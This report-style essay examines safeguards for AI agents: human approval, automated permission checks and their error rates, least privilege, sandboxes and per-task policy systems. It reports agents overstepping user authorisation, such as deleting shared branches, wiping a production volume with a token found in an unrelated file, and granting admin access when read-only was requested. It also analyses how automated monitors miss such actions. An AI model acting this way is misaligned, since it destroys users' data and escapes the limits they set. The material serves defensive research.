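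Google combines the three designs in auto browse, a Chrome feature that lets its Gemini model operate websites. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user checks a plan and clicks a button to start the task. Gemini should then get the user's approval before it sends a message, changes the user's data or submits a form. It may leave the final step of a payment to the user, who can take over or stop the task at any time. Google still warns that Gemini might buy something without permission, and calls monitoring the most important protection.

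A confirmation step is less dependable when it relies on the model to ask. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, to ask before purchases, emails and other actions with outside effects. In the tests in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it asked before 91.0% of the relevant actions, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. Two versions of Operator scored 90.8% and 92.1%. For financial transactions and high-stakes messages, ChatGPT agent asked at least 99.9% of the time. According to a second-hand summary by Tabbit, GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, scored 98% for financial transactions and 93% for confirmations in general.

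ChatGPT agent also had a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites such as email and bank accounts. It paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the conversation. A user was therefore likely to be present while the agent worked, but may not have been paying attention.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check, called auto mode, the default for Claude Code users on its individual and team plans. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

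Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers as part of the evidence for the change. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm.

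The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%), and the automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command. The other two figures below follow from the totals.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

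Together, the two reviewers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so an inattentive person would have added less than one percentage point to what the automated check caught alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline usually called approval fatigue. The automated check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since people who get through 50 requests in a session may be the ones who click fastest.

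The comparison has several limitations. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the figures to support a change to it. The testers had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code, because it was not their own, and developers would probably be more careful with their own projects. The planted commands also suited the automated check because they were clearly dangerous and presumably not needed for anything the tester had requested, whereas deleting branches at least resembles what the user asked for. Finally, the published figures do not include how many harmless commands either reviewer stopped, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

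Still, these problems can't easily explain such a large gap. Developers three times as careful as the testers would have stopped about 41% of the commands, less than half as many as the check stopped.

### Single actions and plans in everyday use

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The higher rate suggests that people read plans and respond to them, though they may reject a plan just to change a detail. Users could reject only 3% of actions and still be reviewing them carefully, because if one action in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would reject 1%.

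When a request is vague, users can catch a wrong interpretation more easily by reviewing a plan than by approving individual commands, provided the plan identifies the targets. They see the plan once, before the work starts, and can compare the agent's interpretation with what they wanted. A command arrives in the middle of other work, and the user may need technical knowledge to tell what it will do. A plan to "delete stale branches" is still too vague, because it doesn't specify which branches the agent considers stale.

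Users often avoid approval requests, which is clearer evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approvals switched off, and many users have rules that allow common commands without approval each time. OpenAI has seen similar habits among Codex users.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

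This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag sessions in one mode more often than in the other. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto-mode sessions. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto-mode sessions would then contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall.

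### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's earlier study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

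Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this explanation but do not prove it, because experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or correct it (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most interruptions had little to do with preventing damage. Claude also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or get approval (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the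 simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it.

The study also examined 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. Only 0.8% of these actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a harness that asked the user to approve only irreversible actions would produce about eight requests in a task with 1,000 tool calls, a number few users would tire of.

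Those eight actions are hard to identify in advance. The PocketOS agent said it had assumed its deletion would affect only the test system. Anthropic's 0.8% figure is uncertain for a similar reason, because Claude classified the calls from their context and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where many changes are easy to reverse, so the share could be higher in other kinds of work.

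### How the automated check decides

Anthropic's check is meant to assess whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. Anthropic describes the process as follows.

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later.
2. Other actions, including shell commands, go to a separate model. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output.
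3. This model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the model reasons about the same material in more detail. It compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
5. If the model still decides to block the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and involve the user.

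The check treats everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, so the check would block the deletion in the branch incident. In another case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and the check blocked it.

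Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check so that the agent cannot use them to get a bad action approved. In Anthropic's tests, the check was worse at catching oversteps when it was shown the explanations and the tools' output. But hiding the output means that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent issues a command to cancel job 4127, the check cannot tell whether the agent took the number from a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

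### Error rates

Anthropic tested the check in March 2026 on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real oversteps. The check blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the oversteps. With so few oversteps, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any oversteps that nobody noticed.

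Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. The table shows the expected results at Anthropic's measured rates, for the quick decision alone and for the full check.

| | Quick decision alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | About 9 | About 8 |
| Dangerous actions missed | About 1 | About 2 |
| Harmless actions blocked | About 850 | About 40 |

The detailed reasoning removes about 810 false alarms but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. Even then, about five in six of the blocked actions are harmless, because harmless actions are far more common. A false alarm usually does little damage, since the agent can try another way without disturbing the user. A deletion that the check misses can be permanent, so misses should count more than false alarms.

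Anthropic said in March that the automated check was a clear improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. In August the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

OpenAI has published comparable figures for Auto-review, an automated check in Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox and asks for approval before acting outside it. Auto-review sends those requests to a separate agent. OpenAI notes that this changes only the reviewer and does not widen Codex's permissions.

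*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person approving by hand would have had to review 720 requests instead of three.

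On artificial examples of overeager behaviour, Auto-review refused 90.3% of the actions it should have refused and missed 9.7%. Anthropic's check missed 17%, but these figures do not show which check is better, because OpenAI used invented cases and Anthropic used real ones. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the shares in their illustration depend on the task and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

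Google has a similar check in Chrome. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes a separate model that compares a summary of each proposed action with the user's original goal and can veto the action. Google gives no error rates there, so its check cannot be compared with the others.

### How far the user's consent reaches

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but overestimated how much the user had agreed to. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent was about to force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history. The check treated the user's words as permission, although cleaning up a pull request does not require overwriting anything. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of later ones like it. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no version whose benefits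 outweighed its drawbacks.

A second model that checks the agent's commands works from the same vague request that misled the agent. It can recognize that a command deletes branches, but if the user only wrote "clean up old branches", it cannot know about a limit the user never stated. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's check on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate.

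A later experiment separated poor judgement from missing information. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up branches and build files. Each task had a list of the objects the agent was allowed to change, but the request did not always make clear which objects it included. For instance, one request asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying to delete only the user's own files.

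The three products' checks approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the oversteps their agents attempted. They also blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions, and the tests showed no reliable sign that they could distinguish oversteps from authorised actions. But 132 of the 143 oversteps broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The checks could have blocked those actions as a precaution, but they had no access to the rule.

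Yang and colleagues then ran the checks on the recorded actions again, with and without a sentence added to each request. The sentence stated the permitted environment, owner and part of the software.

| Check | Oversteps approved: original request | Oversteps approved: limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Authorised actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
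| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Adding one sentence to the requests reduced both kinds of error. With the original requests, stronger models did not reliably help. Codex's check approved 77 of 84 oversteps with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. A stronger model reduced Claude Code's misses from ten to one out of 24, but only because it refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block.

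The checks were also inconsistent. Claude Code's check reviewed the same 24 oversteps three times with the original wording and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Its percentages in the table are rough because they are based on so few actions.

In a common test with nine models, giving the check the tools' output did not reduce misses under the original requests, but it reduced them from 9% to 2% once the request stated the user's limits. Knowing that a file belongs to Sam does not help if nobody has said that Sam's files are off limits. The effect was largest for cancelled jobs, where the command contains only a number and misses fell from 60% to 4%. Claude Code's check does not receive this output, so clearer instructions alone will not fix all of its mistakes.

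Codex's check rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of the 30 oversteps that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, usually because the action looked small or reversible. Under Horvitz's rule, a low risk can justify acting on an uncertain guess, but not breaking a limit the user has stated, because the agent no longer has to guess whether the user wants the action.

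Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checks. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents attempted an overstep. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. For Qwen Code it rose only from 21% to 49%, partly because the agent kept trying to save notes it was not allowed to write.

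These are best-case results, because the researchers took the extra sentences from the answer key. A real user may forget a limit or get it wrong, and the researchers did not test incomplete statements. They also left the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so the high miss rates do not describe ordinary work, where many requests name their target. When requests named the target, each of the three agents attempted to overstep on at most 3% of them.

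### Tracing each detail to its source

Another way to check authorisation is to ask where each part of an action came from. She and colleagues call this provenance analysis, a term from databases, where it means tracing a result back to the data that produced it. Their method, ProvenanceGuard, examines actions that would change something and applies three tests in turn, one for each kind of mistake described earlier:

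1. Does the tool fit the step the agent is working on?
2. Does every value come from the user's request or from earlier results? It need not appear word for word. If the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, a payment of $1,700 has a source. A payment of $300 does not if the user wrote $30.
3. Is this the only action that the request and the context support? A model looks for suitable actions without seeing the agent's choice, so that it does not simply find reasons to agree. If it finds more than one, the method blocks the action.

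Deleting branches on the server would pass the first two tests, because a delete command fits the request and the branch names come from a real list. It should fail the third, because deleting only local branches fits the request just as well. The harness could then ask the user which they meant.

She and colleagues compared this method with asking a model directly whether an action matched the user's intention, and with a single prompt that described the idea of provenance. They used 11 models and two sets of recorded tasks. Most tasks in the first set, from Agent-SafetyBench, are requests with missing information. The second set, WorkBench, contains workplace tasks with a known correct sequence of actions.

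| | Direct question | Single provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Bad runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Good runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The method worked best where requests lacked information, the problem its third test is designed to detect. On WorkBench, most of the reduction in misses came from the idea of provenance itself, but only the separate tests reduced the number of successful runs that were stopped. Some of those stops may have been right, because an agent can reach the expected result by guessing. The small rise in needless stops on Agent-SafetyBench could be due to chance, because it is based on 34 runs.

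ProvenanceGuard used an average of 3.6 model calls per case and cost about 1.1 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for the direct question. It relies on the agent's own plan for the current step, so it can approve an action that serves a mistaken plan. It also cannot check text that the agent composes, such as the body of an email, because new text has no source to trace.

The third test is as strict as the rule that Li and colleagues tested on apartment choices. It would stop both a harmless local deletion and a deletion on a shared server. At the WorkBench rate, about one successful run in eight would still interrupt the user. A developer could limit the third test to actions that are hard to reverse, so users would have fewer requests to read.

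## Limited permissions, isolation and undo

Limiting an agent's access blocks actions without requiring a reviewer to judge whether the user wanted them. For example, an agent without a credential for the shared server cannot delete branches there, however it interprets the request. Other safeguards allow the action but make it easy to undo.

### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this ideal in 1975, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). Companies granted access by job role instead, because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions each task needs.

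*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the levels at which the principle applies. The last column below shows how each level applies to cleaning up branches on the user's own machine.

| Level | What the limit covers | For the branch clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent can see | Git, but not email |
| Step | Whether the current step needs the tool | No deleting while the agent is still listing |
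| Arguments | Which object, recipient or amount | Only branches on this machine |
| Data | How much of a tool's output the agent sees | Names and dates, but not the code |
| Delegation | What a helper agent may do | A helper that lists branches cannot delete them |

Ordinary permissions are usually coarser. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that gives an app access to an account without the user's password. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth permission covers a kind of operation, such as starting a bank transfer, rather than the particular transfer the user asked for. Git has a similar problem. The same command, push, uploads work to a server and deletes branches there, so a credential for uploading usually permits deletion too, unless the server has a rule against it.

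*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several programs that developers use to build agents. It found that the programs controlled which tools an agent could use but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised.

### The branch request under four settings

Some limits prevent a wrong choice, while others only cap the damage it does. The table shows the difference for the instruction "clean up old branches". It uses the invented figures from the earlier example, where a wrong deletion takes five minutes to fix on the user's machine and 5,000 minutes on the shared server. It also assumes restoring branches from a 30-day recovery store takes 20 minutes.

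| Setting | Wrong readings still possible | Time lost to a wrong reading | Legitimate requests that now fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | All of them | 5 minutes on the machine, 5,000 on the server | None |
| Local branches only | Deleting the wrong branches from the user's machine | 5 minutes | "Delete my finished branches from the server" |
| A preview that lists the deletions first | All of them, if the user approves a wrong list | 1 minute if the user spots the mistake, otherwise as with full access | Clean-ups that run overnight with nobody there to read the list |
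| Deletion with 30-day recovery | All of them | Up to 20 minutes if someone notices in time, otherwise as with full access | "Permanently delete the branch with the customer data in it" |

Only the second setting makes a wrong choice impossible, and only for the server. It also blocks users who want the server cleaned up.

The preview helps only if the user notices that a list is wrong. If the user misses one wrong list in 20, a wrong list for the server still wastes about 250 minutes on average.

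An agent can act with less certainty if its mistakes can be undone. Under Horvitz's rule, an agent that cannot ask should permanently delete branches from the server only if it is more than 99.9% sure. If a mistake takes 20 minutes to undo and the right deletion saves five minutes, the threshold falls to 20/(5 + 20), or 80%. But that assumes somebody always notices the mistake within 30 days, before the copies expire. If one wrong deletion in 20 goes unnoticed until then, the average loss is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 5,000 = 269 minutes, and the threshold rises to about 98%. This could easily happen if the colleague who would have noticed is on a long leave. An automatic message to the owner of each deleted branch would help.

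Combining a preview with 30-day recovery reduces the average loss from a wrong reading on the server from about 250 minutes to about 14, if overlooking the mistake in the preview and failing to notice it within 30 days are independent. They may not be, since a user who doesn't recognise a colleague's branch in the preview is unlikely to notice later that it is gone.

### Sandboxes, credentials, spending limits and backups

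Developers have several other ways to limit what an agent can reach or to recover from what it does. Each leaves gaps.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Confines commands to certain files and network addresses | Mistakes inside the sandbox, and anything the user connects to it |
| Separate test and production credentials | Keep work on a test system away from the live one | Tasks on the live system, and live credentials the agent finds elsewhere |
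| Short-lived credentials | Stop working when the task or a set time ends | Anything the agent does before then |
| Spending limit | Caps what the agent can pay | Unwanted purchases below the limit, and damage other than spending |
| Checkpoint | Saves a state the user can return to | Changes outside the saved files, such as emails already sent |
| Independent backup | Keeps a copy that the agent's credentials cannot reach | Work done since the last copy |

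A sandbox protects best when the task needs nothing outside it. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because the user has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Cleaning up branches on a server, for example, needs the network. Once the user opens a connection with permission to delete, the sandbox no longer protects colleagues' branches there.

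The PocketOS accident shows the limits of several other safeguards. The agent was working on the test system, but it found a token for the live one in an unrelated file. Separate credentials would have helped only if the live token had been somewhere the agent could not read. Making the token expire after an hour would have helped only if it had already expired when the agent found it, because the deletion took nine seconds. The company's recent backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, so they were not independent of it.

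Short-lived access is more useful when an agent needs something only briefly during a long task. In an example from *Lingering Authority* (2026), an agent changes a timeout setting in a program. It mostly needs one source file and one test, but it also briefly needs the code that converts the program's data for storage. A fixed list of permitted files would keep that code accessible for the whole run. The paper's system, Portico, grants access when the agent reaches that step and withdraws it afterwards.

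A $20 spending limit would have stopped Operator's $31.43 grocery order, but not an unwanted $19 order. It would not have stopped five such orders either, unless it applied to total spending.

Most of these safeguards work outside the model. Ji and colleagues propose going further, with an operating system that intercepts destructive actions, such as deleting a whole folder tree or changing a live traffic route, and blocks them or requires outside confirmation. Ji and colleagues have not tested this system, but it would work even if the model and the harness both failed. It would matter most on shared systems, where agents in their benchmark overstepped most often.

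### Policies that software writes for each task

Few users will list the permissions each task needs before making a request, so researchers have built systems that generate the list automatically. An ordinary program then enforces it, applying the rules the same way every time. Researchers designed these systems largely to resist hostile instructions hidden in emails and web pages, but the same limits can also stop the assistant's own mistakes.

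Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a system from Google. It works as follows.

1. A language model reads the user's request and some information that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and the names of files and folders. It does not see the contents of emails, where an attacker could hide instructions.
2. The model writes a rule for each command the agent might use, with a reason in plain language. The developer can let the user approve these rules.
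3. The agent proposes an action, and a program checks it against the rules.
4. If the rules forbid the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

For instance, a user called Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send emails only from Alice, only to work addresses, and only with the word "urgent" in the subject, and it forbids deleting emails. This prevents much harm, but it also blocks a reply with the subject "Server down".

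Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 tasks that needed some judgement, such as backing up "important" files. The table shows the average over five trials.

| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 |

The agent completed two fewer tasks with Conseca than without restrictions, a drop of about one-seventh. The suggested reason is that Conseca blocked steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent could not find another way to do the task. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, so a newer one might recover more often.

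Conseca writes its policy once, while Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) revises the policy as the agent learns more. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's latest to-do email says, the agent has to read the email to learn what the task involves.

1. A language model writes a first policy from the request. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes a wider policy that also allows reading emails and posting to Slack.
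3. A program compares the two policies. The new one allows more, so it needs approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model then proposes to allow posts only to that name, and this change takes effect automatically because it allows less.

A policy defines which tool calls the agent is allowed to make. A new policy can remove allowed tool calls without approval, but adding any requires approval.

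On office, banking and travel tasks, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. The main test approved all of these automatically, so it doesn't show whether people would approve the right ones.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the agent's plan instead of the request.

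1. The agent lists the operations it intends to carry out, such as reading a message and sending a reply.
2. A program looks up which of the service's permissions allow each operation.
3. It picks the set of permissions that covers the plan at the lowest total cost. The cost of a permission is the number of operations it allows.
4. The user chooses whether to grant any new permission once, for the session or permanently.
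5. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and checks every call before passing it on.

The third step is harder than it sounds because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations can run under more than one permission. If a plan needs two operations, a single permission that allows five operations, including those two, is a better choice than two narrow permissions that allow three and four, which add up to seven. There may also be no single best set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope does not discuss whether more than one set can have the lowest total.

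Language models were less exact when Zhu and colleagues asked them to pick the permissions for a given plan. Commercial models found the minimal set 70% to 83% of the time, and open-source models 20% to 34%. When the commercial models were wrong, they mostly granted more than the plan needed.

None of the three papers separately reports how often the system blocked legitimate actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should report these false denials, along with the burden on users. Without that rate, the best available figure is Conseca's loss of two tasks in 20.

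### When the request is vague

A policy derived from "clean up old branches" has to settle the same questions as the agent. The three systems deal with this differently.

| System | Source of the policy | What happens if the request is vague |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | The request and trusted information | The model guesses, and the user may get to review its rules |
| Progent | The request, then the results of tool calls | The first policy may allow too much, but later expansions need approval |
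| MiniScope | The agent's plan | The policy fits the agent's reading, and the user approves a type of access |

Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the quality of a policy is limited by how well the model understands the user's preferences. Shi and colleagues warn that an ambiguous request may produce a policy that is too broad. If Progent's first policy allowed the agent to delete any branch with no work in three months, the agent could delete colleagues' branches without asking anyone. If the first policy covered only the user's machine, the agent would need approval before deleting branches on the server. When a request is vague, the first policy should allow only what the narrowest reasonable reading of the request requires, so that the user has to approve anything broader.

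MiniScope is the least able to catch a wrong target. It might ask the user to let the agent send and delete Gmail messages, but once the user agrees, it does not check whether the agent deletes the right message. Zhu and colleagues say the system could also check individual targets, but they deliberately made its permissions coarser because users who have to approve every detail may stop reading the requests.

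Deciding in advance what access a task needs is still difficult in newer work. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system in which a model's prediction sets the maximum access for the whole task before any of the project's text is available. This prevents hostile text from influencing the prediction, but it also prevents the model from using clues in the project's text about what the user meant. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the AuthBench benchmark showed that leading models can withhold access a task needs while granting access it doesn't need.

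A better approach may be to set the limits separately from the request. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, stating the user's limits stopped the agents from overstepping. Eight sentences covered all 128 tasks because they described kinds of object instead of listing individual targets. A team could write similar rules once, for example that an agent may delete only branches belonging to the person who asked. A vague request would then leave much less undecided. The experiment did not test whether people can write such rules correctly and keep them up to date.

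### How limits loosen in use

People tend to loosen even good limits once they start working with them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking, according to Anthropic. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or run Git. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule had let Claude Code run nearly anything.

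Anthropic says the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had switched approvals off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Each choice probably made sense at the time, since a developer who runs Python all day gains little from approving it every few minutes. But the permission remains when the task changes, and it then applies to requests the developer didn't have in mind when granting it.

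Claude Code's auto mode counters this by ignoring rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, while keeping narrow ones such as permission to run a code formatter. The broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic admits that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete. Organisations can also add prohibitions that the automated check never waives, even if a user asks. A ban on deleting server branches would suit this feature, and a person who wanted to delete one could still run the command by hand.

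Some AI assistants request broader permissions than they need when they connect to other services. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connections requested with those their tools needed, and found six connections that requested more than necessary. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions for 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It could modify and delete emails, although the interface described it as read-only.

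A simulation of three months of Gmail use shows how least privilege can weaken over time. A simulated user who always chose "Always allow" had to confirm only the first few requests. After that, the agent held every permission it had needed so far, so a later mistake could involve any of them. Depending on the kind of simulated user, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation. Stricter simulated users granted narrower permissions but faced more of the interruptions that lead people to stop reading requests. Permissions that expire after a session avoid some of this build-up, as long as renewing them isn't so tedious that users make them permanent.

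### Limits and general usefulness

The main objection to these limits is that a tightly limited assistant is no longer general-purpose. In an extreme case, Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a fixed policy that forbade all changes, and the agent completed none of its tasks. Limits also made Siri and Alexa less general, though to a lesser degree.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how realistic company restrictions affect AI models. They ran 12 models on 89 command-line tasks with full access, then without administrator rights, and then with added limits on network addresses and writable folders. The strictest setting lowered every model's success rate by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and made every model more expensive to run.

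| Model | Change in success rate | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

These losses are substantial, but tasks made impossible by the limits explain only part of them. Of the 89 tasks, 82 were still possible under the strictest setting. The standard solution still worked for 50, and the researchers wrote a permitted alternative for the other 32. The seven impossible tasks can account for at most 7.9 points of any model's loss. At least 10.4 points of Sonnet 5's loss came from tasks it could still have done within the rules. Agents often ran out of time or produced a wrong solution after the system blocked them.

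The agents also learned of each restriction only when a command failed. An agent that knows the rules in advance might plan around them, but the study did not test this. Losing administrator rights lowered Luna's success rate from 71.9% to 56.6%, and adding network and folder limits then lowered it to 53.9%. A company that has already removed administrator rights could therefore add the other two limits with a fairly small further drop in success.

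The best reply to the objection is that limits can change from task to task. Davidovich and colleagues applied the same restrictions to everything, so a task that needed administrator rights failed. An assistant that gets different access for each task can do many kinds of work, even though it can do little outside the current task. This works only if the assistant can request more access when a task needs it, and if these requests are rare enough for the user to read. In Progent's tests, 6% of policy updates needed approval, which is encouraging, but the tasks were fairly simple.

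Undo reduces the conflict further because it doesn't require restricting what the agent can do. Keeping deleted branches recoverable for thirty days blocks hardly any legitimate branch requests, while limiting the agent to local branches blocks every clean-up of the server. Developers can give an agent more freedom where a service offers dependable recovery. Tight limits are most worthwhile for payments, sent messages and irreversible deletions.
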